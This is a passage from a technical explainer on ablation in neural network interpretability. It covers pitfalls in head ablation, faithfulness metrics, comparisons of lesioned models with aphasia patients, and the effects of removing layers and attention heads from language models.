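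Suppose that a block has two heads, which output the single numbers *z*₁ and *z*₂, and that the projection maps these to (*z*₁ + 3*z*₂, 2*z*₁ + *z*₂). If both heads output 1, the block's output is (4, 3). Removing head 1 correctly gives (3, 1). The faulty hook instead zeroes the first entry of the block's output, which gives (0, 3). This deletes 3 units that came from head 2 and keeps 2 units that came from head 1.

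A run with this mistake looks normal because the program finishes, the model's predictions change, and some heads appear to matter more than others. But across the 144 heads, the faulty and correct effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads by effect size. In DistilGPT2, a smaller, six-layer relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no head in common.

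Huang guards against the error with automatic tests that run before the experiment. They check that the hook zeroes the requested numbers at the projection's input, that it leaves the others unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output. Huang found the error in one program, so it is unclear how many published results it affects.

### Scores that cannot move

GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right. Because of this floor effect, no ablation can lower its accuracy, and a researcher who scored accuracy would conclude that every head is unnecessary for arithmetic.

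The model was right 99.5 per cent of the time on the copying task. An ablation lowers this accuracy only if it makes a wrong word more likely than the right one. The log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 per cent. Removing one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would bring the probability down to about 29 per cent. A word with that probability can easily still be the model's first choice, in which case accuracy doesn't change.

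Log-probability is useful in both situations. The correct answers to the sums had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and this value can still fall.

Plain probability also cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, encountered this limit in a task where GPT-2 small names the person who receives something. They swapped a name in the prompt so that the model predicted the wrong person, which reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03. They then patched in each head's activation from the original prompt, one head at a time, and measured how the probability changed.

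Some heads in this model work against the right answer, so restoring one of them should lower that answer's probability. But the probability started at 0.03, so it couldn't fall by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant a fall of about 0.027. One head already known to oppose the right answer had an effect of −0.022, so it wasn't detected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and the method missed both known opposing heads.

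They recommend the logit difference instead. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Unlike a probability, it can fall below zero, and it detected the opposing heads. It also cancels any contribution that raises both names' logits equally, so removing a head that only makes names in general more likely lowers the right name's probability but doesn't change the logit difference. However, the logit difference covers only two words, so it may hardly change if an ablation makes the model answer with something else entirely.

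### What to compare a drop with

If a researcher ranks 144 attention heads by their effects, some will come out on top even if the differences are mostly luck. Testing each head separately at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about seven false positives if none had a real effect. Neuroscientists made this problem famous in 2009 by scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Their analysis found apparent activity in the fish's brain when they didn't correct for the number of tests.

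*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that experiment and proposes that researchers treat claims about how a network works as statistical claims about causes. It also argues that adding a missing correction would not fully solve the problem in AI, because a record of what a network computed is often compatible with several explanations. Better statistics can therefore establish that an effect is real without showing what the component does.

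Huang split the copying prompts into two halves before measuring anything, to guard against heads whose effects looked large only by chance. Huang used the first half only to select the five heads with the largest effects, and the second half only to measure them. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). The selected heads' average effect on the second half was 0.412 nats.

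To see whether 0.412 nats is a large effect, Huang compared it with the effects of 1,000 random draws of five heads. Those effects averaged 0.029 nats, 90% of them were between −0.033 and 0.113, and none reached 0.412.

Random heads may be too weak a control, however, because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. Huang therefore made another 1,000 draws, matching the number of selected heads in each layer and excluding the selected heads. This control had a higher average effect, 0.051 nats, but again no draw came close to the effect of the selected heads. Neither chance nor a general property of their layers explains that effect. These figures average the effects of ablating heads one at a time, so they don't show what would happen if all five were ablated together.

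A head can pass all these tests because the model needs it for nearly everything. Huang tested for this by subtracting each head's effect on the sums from its effect on copying. This difference, called specificity, averaged 0.139 nats for the selected heads, so removing one of them had an average effect of about 0.273 nats on the sums, two-thirds of its effect on copying. Random sets of five heads had an average specificity of 0.011 nats, but about 8 per cent of them had a specificity at least as high as that of the selected heads (*p* = 0.078).

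Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting the result whatever it was. Ablating the selected heads again had a larger effect on copying than either control. But their specificity fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27 per cent of the random sets now matched it (*p* = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, specificity was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it.

The GPT-2 heads matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to it. The sums are also a weak comparison task because GPT-2 small can't do them. The answer had a probability of only 1 in 1,700 before ablation, so lowering it further doesn't show that the model lost an ability. A task that the model performs well would have been more informative. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the 0.412 nats may come from the unnatural zeros rather than the lost information.

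### One circuit, many scores

The same choices affect whole circuits. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. On the task with the names, the score is

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model).

If the full model favours the right name by 3.0 and the circuit alone favours it by 2.7, faithfulness is 90 per cent. Faithfulness can exceed 100 per cent if the ablated parts opposed the right name. An average can also look better than the individual results, because a circuit that scores 20 per cent on one prompt and 180 per cent on another averages 100 per cent.

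Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the network (layers, heads or neurons, for example)
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, a single connection, or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a run on an altered prompt
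- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The example options could be combined in 384 ways, though not all of these make sense. In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made the same six choices.

Some of the choices change what the score means. A researcher can run the model on the original prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. If the intervention covers every outside connection, information about the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Alternatively, the researcher can run the model on the altered prompt and restore the original activations inside the circuit. Components outside the circuit can then use the restored activations to help produce the answer, so the score may include their contribution. The scores from both procedures are called faithfulness. Miller and colleagues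 conclude that such scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

Zhang and Nanda had found the same sensitivity when searching for important components rather than scoring a finished circuit. An influential 2022 study had disrupted the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", with random noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP blocks, at the subject's last token. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with another real one, such as the Colosseum, the clear peak in measured importance around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the setting.

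The choice of metric also affected the result. With real subjects swapped in, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Noise may give misleading results because it disrupts components the researcher didn't mean to test. On the task with the names, the heads that copy the name they attend to gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name on normal prompts. After the names were swapped, these heads still behaved normally but attended to the other name. After noise was added, they split their attention, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested no model above 6 billion parameters.

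These studies date from 2023 and 2024, but the difficulty persists in newer work. *Through the Looking Glass* also found that how well the selected components worked alone depended heavily on the replacement value.

### Stroke patients as an outside standard

All the checks so far compare a model with itself. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), a group at the University of South Carolina, tried to find a standard outside the model in people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, they gave a damaged language model the same tests as stroke patients and compared their errors. The journal *Patterns* has published the work, according to Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*.

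The researchers used LLaVA-1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images. They damaged one layer at a time by multiplying a share of its weights by random noise, which corrupted components rather than removing them. The model then named pictures and completed sentences from two standard clinical tests. The researchers classified each answer as correct or as one of six types of error, including errors of meaning ("goat" for a sheep) and errors of sound ("sheeb").

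A statistical model built from the patients' records predicts where a person's brain damage lies from their mix of errors. The database covers 410 patients, but only 214 had usable data for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. The prediction is rough. For naming, it explained 26 per cent of the variation between patients in the best-predicted region.

For each damaged version of LLaVA, the researchers used this statistical model to predict a brain lesion from its errors. They compared the prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the lesions of randomly chosen groups of five. The similar patients' lesions matched the prediction better in 67.1 per cent of 1,987 cases for naming and 68.3 per cent of 2,228 cases for sentence completion, but the improvement was small: the correlation between predicted and actual lesions rose by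 an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because LLaVA contributes only its mix of errors to the comparison. The statistical model was trained on these same patients to predict lesions from errors, so for any mix of errors it should tend to predict lesions like those of patients with a similar mix. The random baseline varies the patients but keeps LLaVA's errors, so it can't rule out that an invented list of errors would do as well. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, but they acknowledge that this division may come from the patients' data rather than from the language model. Some of them have a financial interest in patents on the method. Fridriksson told Europa Press that the match is between patterns of failure, not between structures.

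In a stricter follow-up test from the same university, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared errors on individual pictures, because a model could make the same proportions of errors as a patient while failing on different pictures. They predicted that LLaVA's errors of meaning would fall on the same pictures as the patients' errors, but that its errors of sound would not, because LLaVA assembles words from fragments of text and has no stage that assembles sounds.

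Yang and colleagues tested 88 patients on 175 pictures and collected about 37 million naming attempts from damaged versions of LLaVA. For six of the eight types of response, pictures that produced it in patients also tended to produce it in the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The other two types were real words related to the right one only in sound and invented words unlike it. Their correlations were 0.110 and 0.084, neither distinguishable from zero. This fits the prediction, although Yang and colleagues had left open the outcome for two of the six matching types. Some of the agreement may also come from pictures with rare names, which are probably hard for both people and models. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) likewise reports that the model substituted similar-sounding words much less often than the patients most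 prone to doing so.

Researchers at Stanford reached a less favourable conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, which compares 112,426 texts from five damaged models of about one billion parameters with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. An automatic grader checked both sets for the same clinical symptoms. Every symptom appeared in the models' texts, but in proportions largely unlike those in patients' texts. Some damaged models resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but there were still large differences in how many symptoms occurred and which ones occurred together.

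Ablating a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no detectable symptoms. A list of symptoms can miss damage, as accuracy near its ceiling can, because a model can become less certain without producing odd output. Comparing a damaged model with patients can reveal what kinds of errors it makes, but does not replace a sensitive score or a matched control.

### Checklist for reading an ablation result

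1. Find out where in the computation the hook acts, and whether anyone tested that it changes only the intended numbers. For an attention head, it must act before the output projection.
2. Look up the intact model's score. If it is close to the floor or the ceiling, accuracy says little, and the result needs log-probability or a logit difference.
3. Check whether the researchers tried more than one replacement value.
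4. Check that they selected the components on different data from the data they used to measure the effect.
5. Compare the effect with that of random components, equal in number and from the same layers.
6. If the claim is that a component serves one task in particular, look for its effect on another task that the model performs well.
7. For a circuit, read what the researchers ablated and on which prompts before comparing its faithfulness with any other.

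## Removing whole layers

Researchers can usually skip a layer in the middle of a transformer language model and get nearly the same predictions, even though every layer lies on the route from input to output. A component's position is therefore not a good guide to its functional necessity.

### Why the signal survives

In a network of three layers with residual connections, the final stream is

*x*₃ = *x*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₀) + *f*₂(*x*₁) + *f*₃(*x*₂),

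where *x*₀ is the input and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the stream after the first and second layers. Skipping the second layer deletes the term *f*₂(*x*₁), but *x*₁ itself still reaches the third layer.

The deletion also has an indirect effect, because the third layer now computes *f*₃(*x*₁) instead of *f*₃(*x*₂). In a deeper network, this change would spread through all the later layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) infer that a layer should be easy to remove if it barely changes the stream, since the next layer then receives almost its usual input. They also expect early layers to be harder to remove than late ones, because more layers follow them.

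The first evidence came from image networks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained two networks to classify small photographs: a 15-layer version of VGG, which is a plain chain of layers, and a 110-layer residual network, whose layers are grouped into 54 blocks. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, and deleting one of those had only a modest effect. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave comparable results.

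Veit and colleagues explain this by counting the paths a signal can take through the network. The signal can go through each residual block or around it, so *n* blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes half of them, while deleting a layer of VGG removes the only path. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, about one path in a thousand remained, but the network still classified roughly 80 per cent of the images correctly. The error also rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks, much as an ensemble's error gradually rises when it loses members.

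Deleting any block closes exactly half of the paths, yet some blocks mattered more than others, so the number of paths can't be the whole explanation. The paths also don't contribute independently, since a block's response to the sum of two signals is generally not the sum of its responses to each. The comparison with VGG still shows how much the bypass matters.

### Deleting a layer or undoing its training

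Even in a plain chain, the result depends on what replaces the layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved each network's initial random weights. After training, they reset one layer to its initial weights and left the others unchanged. They called the layer critical if performance collapsed and ambient if performance hardly changed.

In a plain network with three hidden layers that read handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical, meaning that resetting it to its original random weights substantially reduced accuracy. Giving any layer new random weights, however, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The network therefore didn't need what the upper layers had learned, but it did need their original random weights, which the other layers had adapted to during training. The upper layers of VGG networks were also robust to a reset, although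 Veit and colleagues had found that deleting any layer of their VGG made the network fail. A reset tests whether the layer's training was necessary, while a deletion tests whether the network needs a layer there at all.

In residual networks, critical blocks were scattered throughout rather than concentrated at the start, and their number depended on the task. The table gives error rates in per cent for networks of 50 and 152 layers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The reset and removal figures leave out the first block of each stage, where the image changes size.

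| Network and task | Intact | One block reset (average) | Trained without these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 41.50 |

Resetting one block of the deeper network raised the error by less than a percentage point on either task. Training without most of the 152 layers raised the error by only 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 but by 9.76 points on ImageNet, so the extra depth mattered mainly for the harder task. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reproduced the main results on ordinary images and also found ResNet-50 much more sensitive to resets when trained on ImageNet.

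### Skipping, swapping and copying layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated Veit and colleagues' deletion test on a transformer. It scored the model by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

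In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of these layers' computations can run in either order. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because its developers trained it with dropout or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

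If the middle layers can change places, they might all be doing the same thing. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested this on Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, and on BERT. They left Llama's weights unchanged, but the standard evaluation of BERT includes some further training, which gave that model a chance to adapt. They compared several ways of running a group of middle layers:

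- skipping the group
- replacing every layer in it with a copy of the centre layer
- running the layers in reverse or random order
- running them all on the same input and averaging the results.

Copying the centre layer was by far the most harmful, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. Skipping the layers did less damage, running them in parallel did less still, and reversing or shuffling them did the least. Middle layers can evidently read a stream written by other middle layers, even in an unusual order, but they can't replace one another. Copying is probably worse than skipping because it adds the same contribution to the stream many times, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

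Layer order mattered most for reasoning. Under most of the rearrangements, scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. Running layers in parallel lowered scores on the other benchmarks gradually but failed on GSM8K. This fits the idea that some layers need results from earlier ones to solve a mathematics problem, while choosing a plausible end to a sentence depends less on layer order.

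### The first and last layers

Skipping or moving the first layer is usually catastrophic. Lad and colleagues consider this layer an extension of the embedding, the table that converts each token into a vector. The later layers learned to work on its output and rarely, if ever, received raw embeddings in training. Without it, their input is far outside its normal range, and the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The next few layers combine the pieces of words and names. Lad and colleagues found attention heads in Pythia that gather the tokens of a long word at its last token. They also found that, in general, attention to the previous five tokens was strongest in the early layers.

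The last layer's output goes straight into the final scores for each word, so no later layer can make up for its removal. Yet by Gromov and colleagues' reasoning, it should be the easiest layer to remove, because no layer comes after it. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed all or part of the last layer of Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity on 100 samples from books. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37 with the whole layer removed, to 12.35 with only the MLP block removed, and to just 7.65 with only the attention heads removed. They conclude that the last MLP block works as part of the classifier that turns the stream into word scores.

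Lad and colleagues found that the final layers have the highest density of neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens, and that MLP blocks there add unusually large vectors to the residual stream. They suggest that this stage removes features that are no longer needed and adjusts the model's confidence. The last layer's sensitivity varies between models, as swapping the last two layers broke Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged.

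### The block-influence score

Testing every combination of layers by ablation would take far too long, so engineers look for a score that predicts which layers they can remove. Men and colleagues proposed block influence, which measures how far a layer turns the stream. If *x* is the stream before the layer and *x*′ the stream after it, then

block influence = 1 − average of (*x* · *x*′) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*x*′‖),

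with the average taken over many tokens. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 5²), or about 100.125. The cosine is 100/100.125 = 0.99875, so the layer's score is about 0.001. If the stream has length 5 instead, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees. The cosine is 5/√50 = 0.707, and the score is 0.29.

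Deep layers tend to score low for this reason. In most current designs, each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so what it adds doesn't grow in proportion to the stream, which keeps getting longer as layers add to it. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained network the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. If the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the first layer scores 0.29, the tenth 0.047 and the eightieth 0.006, even though all these vectors make up equal shares of the final stream.

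A layer with a low score can therefore still be necessary. Suppose the stream has length 100 and points in the same direction for every input, and the model answers "yes" or "no" according to whether the layer added +5 or −5 in another direction. The layer scores 0.001, but without it the model can only guess. Averaging over tokens can also give an important layer a low score. If a layer turns the stream by a right angle on one token in a thousand and does nothing on the rest, it also scores 0.001.

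Block influence still helps predict which layers can be removed from a trained model with little damage. Men and colleagues found that removing layers in order of block influence, lowest first, did less damage than following several other rankings. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares block influence with a ranking based on effective depth, a new measure of how much of its depth a model uses. It also finds block influence better for choosing layers to skip, judged by perplexity. Effective depth may be more useful for comparing whole models. In an exploratory test of eight models, those with a lower effective depth for their number of layers could lose more layers before perplexity worsened.

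### Removing a quarter of the layers or more

Men and colleagues used the score to remove 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 55.0 to 54.7 per cent in their main results, although their introduction gives the second figure as 52.2. Removing 9 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 45.4 to 44.0 per cent, but its result on XSum, which requires the model to summarise a news article, fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The larger model's XSum result fell less, from 23.45 to 17.59.

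The mismatch is even clearer in Llama-2-7B. After Men and colleagues removed nine of its layers, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 43.17 to 43.35 per cent. Judged by that score alone, the nine layers would seem to do nothing, but removing them also raised the model's perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78.

Gromov and colleagues removed even more layers. For each number of layers to remove, they found the run of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, deleted it, and sometimes retrained the model briefly. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat until they had removed about half the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, or 20 per cent in Qwen models. It then dropped abruptly to chance. Retraining moved this threshold only slightly, so accuracy held up mostly because the original networks could do without the deleted layers, not because the remaining layers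 learned to compensate.

Other measures got worse as soon as any layers were removed. Accuracy fell on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The loss on ordinary text after retraining rose slowly and steadily with the number of layers removed.

Answer format does not fully explain which scores fall when layers are removed. HellaSwag scores fall even though the test is multiple-choice, and when Llama-2-70B had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy again stayed roughly flat. Gromov and colleagues tentatively conclude that early layers are critical for storing knowledge, while deep layers are more useful for complicated computations such as mathematical reasoning. The written version of MMLU is a weak test, though, because the intact model scored only about 43 per cent on it, compared with about 69 per cent when it answered directly. Guessing would score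 25 per cent, so accuracy on the written version had much less room to fall.

### When the test requires more than choosing

Researchers have since found the same split in newer models. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models of up to 8 billion parameters, then retrained them on answers generated by the intact models. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 per cent on tests that require a written solution, program or summary.

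More suitable training data didn't close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K problems and tested the models on other GSM8K problems. Llama rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the intact model. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4. They also tested a public model whose developers had removed half its layers and retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score. A small amount of retraining was not enough, though Shrestha and colleagues point out that these results don't prove recovery is impossible.

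Removing single layers helped show what had gone wrong. Some layers were dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and deeper ones in Llama, but removing certain others sharply lowered scores in mathematics and programming. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen wrote programs with many more unmatched brackets. The critical layers differed between models and tasks, and news summaries mostly held up after the removal of one layer.

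Such failures may occur because small errors accumulate in a long answer. If all 100 tokens have to be right and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the whole answer is right only 37 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice question, the model ranks a few options once, so a slightly worse ranking rarely matters. Men and colleagues suspected this was why written tasks suffered more.

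To test whether this was the only reason, Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle of Llama, and the layers that mattered were largely the same as for GSM8K. Removing some layers of Qwen and Llama lowered performance in mathematics and programming while the text remained fluent, so repetitive or rambling text didn't explain the losses either. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model ramble on after a valid answer without lowering its score.

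When a model's first token is wrong, the right answer may still be among its lower-ranked candidates. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *The Benchmark Illusion* after deleting half the individual weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda. When asked when people discovered the Azores, the intact model answered "Around 1427". The pruned model answered "the 15th century", but still picked the right date from a list.

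Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the intact model had answered correctly both by writing out the answer and by picking it from a list. For 39 per cent of those in Swahili and 12 per cent of those in English, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but could no longer write it. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth. On a fixed set of questions, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent.

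*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes another failure, in which pruned models that reason at length before answering reach the correct answer but then repeat themselves, never commit to it, and are marked wrong. Both studies deleted scattered weights rather than whole layers, so their results may not apply to layer removal. In the layer-removal experiments, performance on GSM8K recovered only partly, which suggests that the models had lost more than the last step of selecting an answer. But Shrestha and colleagues did not report where the right token ranked, so in some of their arithmetic failures it may also have ranked close to the top.

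### Whether deep layers are idle

The multiple-choice results led to the claim that language models waste much of their depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this claim by examining the network's internal computations as well as its answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changed as a fraction of its usual size.

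Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly affected what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the next-token prediction about as much. Layers in the second half therefore seemed to adjust the prediction mostly independently instead of building on one another's results.

Next, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. When they converted the stream into word predictions partway through the network, those predictions also began to approach the final ones around the middle. The second half of this model seems to refine the choice of the current word and pass on little that is useful for later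 words.

Protein models, which work on sequences of amino acids instead of words, show a related pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping later layers usually had little effect on the remaining computation. ESM3 was a partial exception, since skipping layers in its first half also had relatively small effects. Models that don't generate sequences in order had a second region, among the early layers, where skipping had weak effects.

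If language models used depth to combine intermediate results, they should use their later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered, weighting each by its effect on later tokens. This average did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to connect to answer a question. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small increase.

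They also trained linear maps to predict the streams of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of an independently trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But this test has the same weakness as block influence. It scores errors by their size, so it could miss a small but decisive new computation.

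These results may mean that much of the depth is wasted. Deep layers barely change the direction of the residual stream, depend little on each other and can often be removed without affecting exam scores. Some of their attention heads may contribute even less. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads which attend mainly to the start-of-text marker are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them leaves accuracy close to normal. Another interpretation is that the layers seem unnecessary only because exam questions are too easy to reveal the loss. Removals that barely affect MMLU scores worsen perplexity and reduce performance in mathematics and programming.

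The second reading explains the ablation results better. A layer isn't idle if skipping it changes the next-token prediction, even if a multiple-choice score stays the same. But it can still be an inefficient use of parameters. Csordás and colleagues make this weaker claim, which is compatible with the losses in mathematics. When a model writes out a solution, it can leave each intermediate result in the text and read it again from the first layer, so solving a long problem doesn't require a long chain of results within one forward pass. It does require choosing each token well, and the later layers seem to help with that.

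Ablation can't show whether the same layers could have learned to do more, because that depends on training. Csordás and colleagues explored this question with 244-million-parameter models trained only on mathematics problems. Unlike the pretrained Llama model, all of them used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers several times, and in models trained to predict only the answers and not the wording of the questions. They examined only four problems this way, but the result suggests that transformers don't inevitably make shallow use of their depth, and that how they use it depends partly on what they learn to predict.

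## Removing attention heads

Skipping a layer removes all its attention heads along with the MLP block, while removing a single head shows the effect of that head alone. Each head has an attention pattern that shows where it collected information, and people often assume that a head with a striking pattern is important. Removing single heads also tests this assumption.

### Isolating one head

At token position *i*, head *h* collects the vector

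*z*ₕ = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ⱼ is what the head can read from position *j* and the attention weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1. The output projection then multiplies this vector by the head's own rows, *W*ₕ. To remove heads selectively, an experimenter can give each one a switch ξ:

block output = ξ₁*z*₁*W*₁ + ξ₂*z*₂*W*₂ + … (plus a constant).

Setting ξₕ to 0, before the terms are added together, is zero ablation of head *h*.

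Some experimenters edit the model's weights instead. Zeroing the two matrices that compute a head's attention weights makes its attention uniform, apart from the effect of any bias terms.

### How many heads a model can lose

The best-known experiments, from 2019, used models that are small by present standards. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in two trained models without retraining them. One was BERT, with 144 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other translated English into French, using an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. Each of its six layers has 16 heads for attention within the encoder, 16 within the decoder, and 16 through which the decoder reads the encoder's output.

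Michel and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed alone, and 4 of those 8 removals raised it. The largest fall was 0.53 points. They used a significance threshold of 1 per cent, so about one of the 96 tests would have passed by chance.

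Next they removed all the heads in a layer except one. In most layers, the best head was enough to maintain performance, although choosing it on the test data inflated the result. When they chose it on separate data, one head was still enough in all of BERT's layers and in half of the translation model's. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where BLEU fell by 13.56 points even when they kept the best head.

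The English sentence can reach the translation only through the heads that link the decoder to the encoder. Removing more than 60 per cent of these heads ruined the output, whereas the model still scored around 30 with only 20 per cent of the heads within either the encoder or the decoder. For the linking heads as a group, position in the network did predict necessity. But their position between encoder and decoder doesn't explain why the last layer mattered so much more than the other five, since all six read the English sentence.

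Removing heads throughout the network was much more harmful than the single removals suggested. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by

*I*ₕ = average of |∂*L*/∂ξₕ|,

which is how steeply the loss changes when someone starts to turn the head's switch. One forward and one backward pass give this slope for every head, while ablation needs a separate run for each. Taking the absolute value stops a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others from appearing irrelevant. Removing heads from the bottom of this ranking worked better than removing them in order of their individual ablation effects. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads and BERT 40 per cent without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. Most heads were dispensable one at a time, but the model still needed most of them.

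Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a larger share by letting the model adapt. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model by a gate between 0 and 1, then continued training with

loss = translation loss + λ × (expected number of open gates).

A larger λ closes more gates, and each gate ended almost fully open or fully closed. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it could not take over the removed heads' functions. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model.

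Michel and colleagues' model lost about 6 points when its encoder kept a similar share of its heads without retraining. Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the extra training in Voita and colleagues' procedure, although that procedure also chose the surviving heads jointly, and the languages and model sizes differ. Voita and colleagues' result therefore shows how few heads the encoder can work with after further training, but doesn't establish how many the original encoder relied on.

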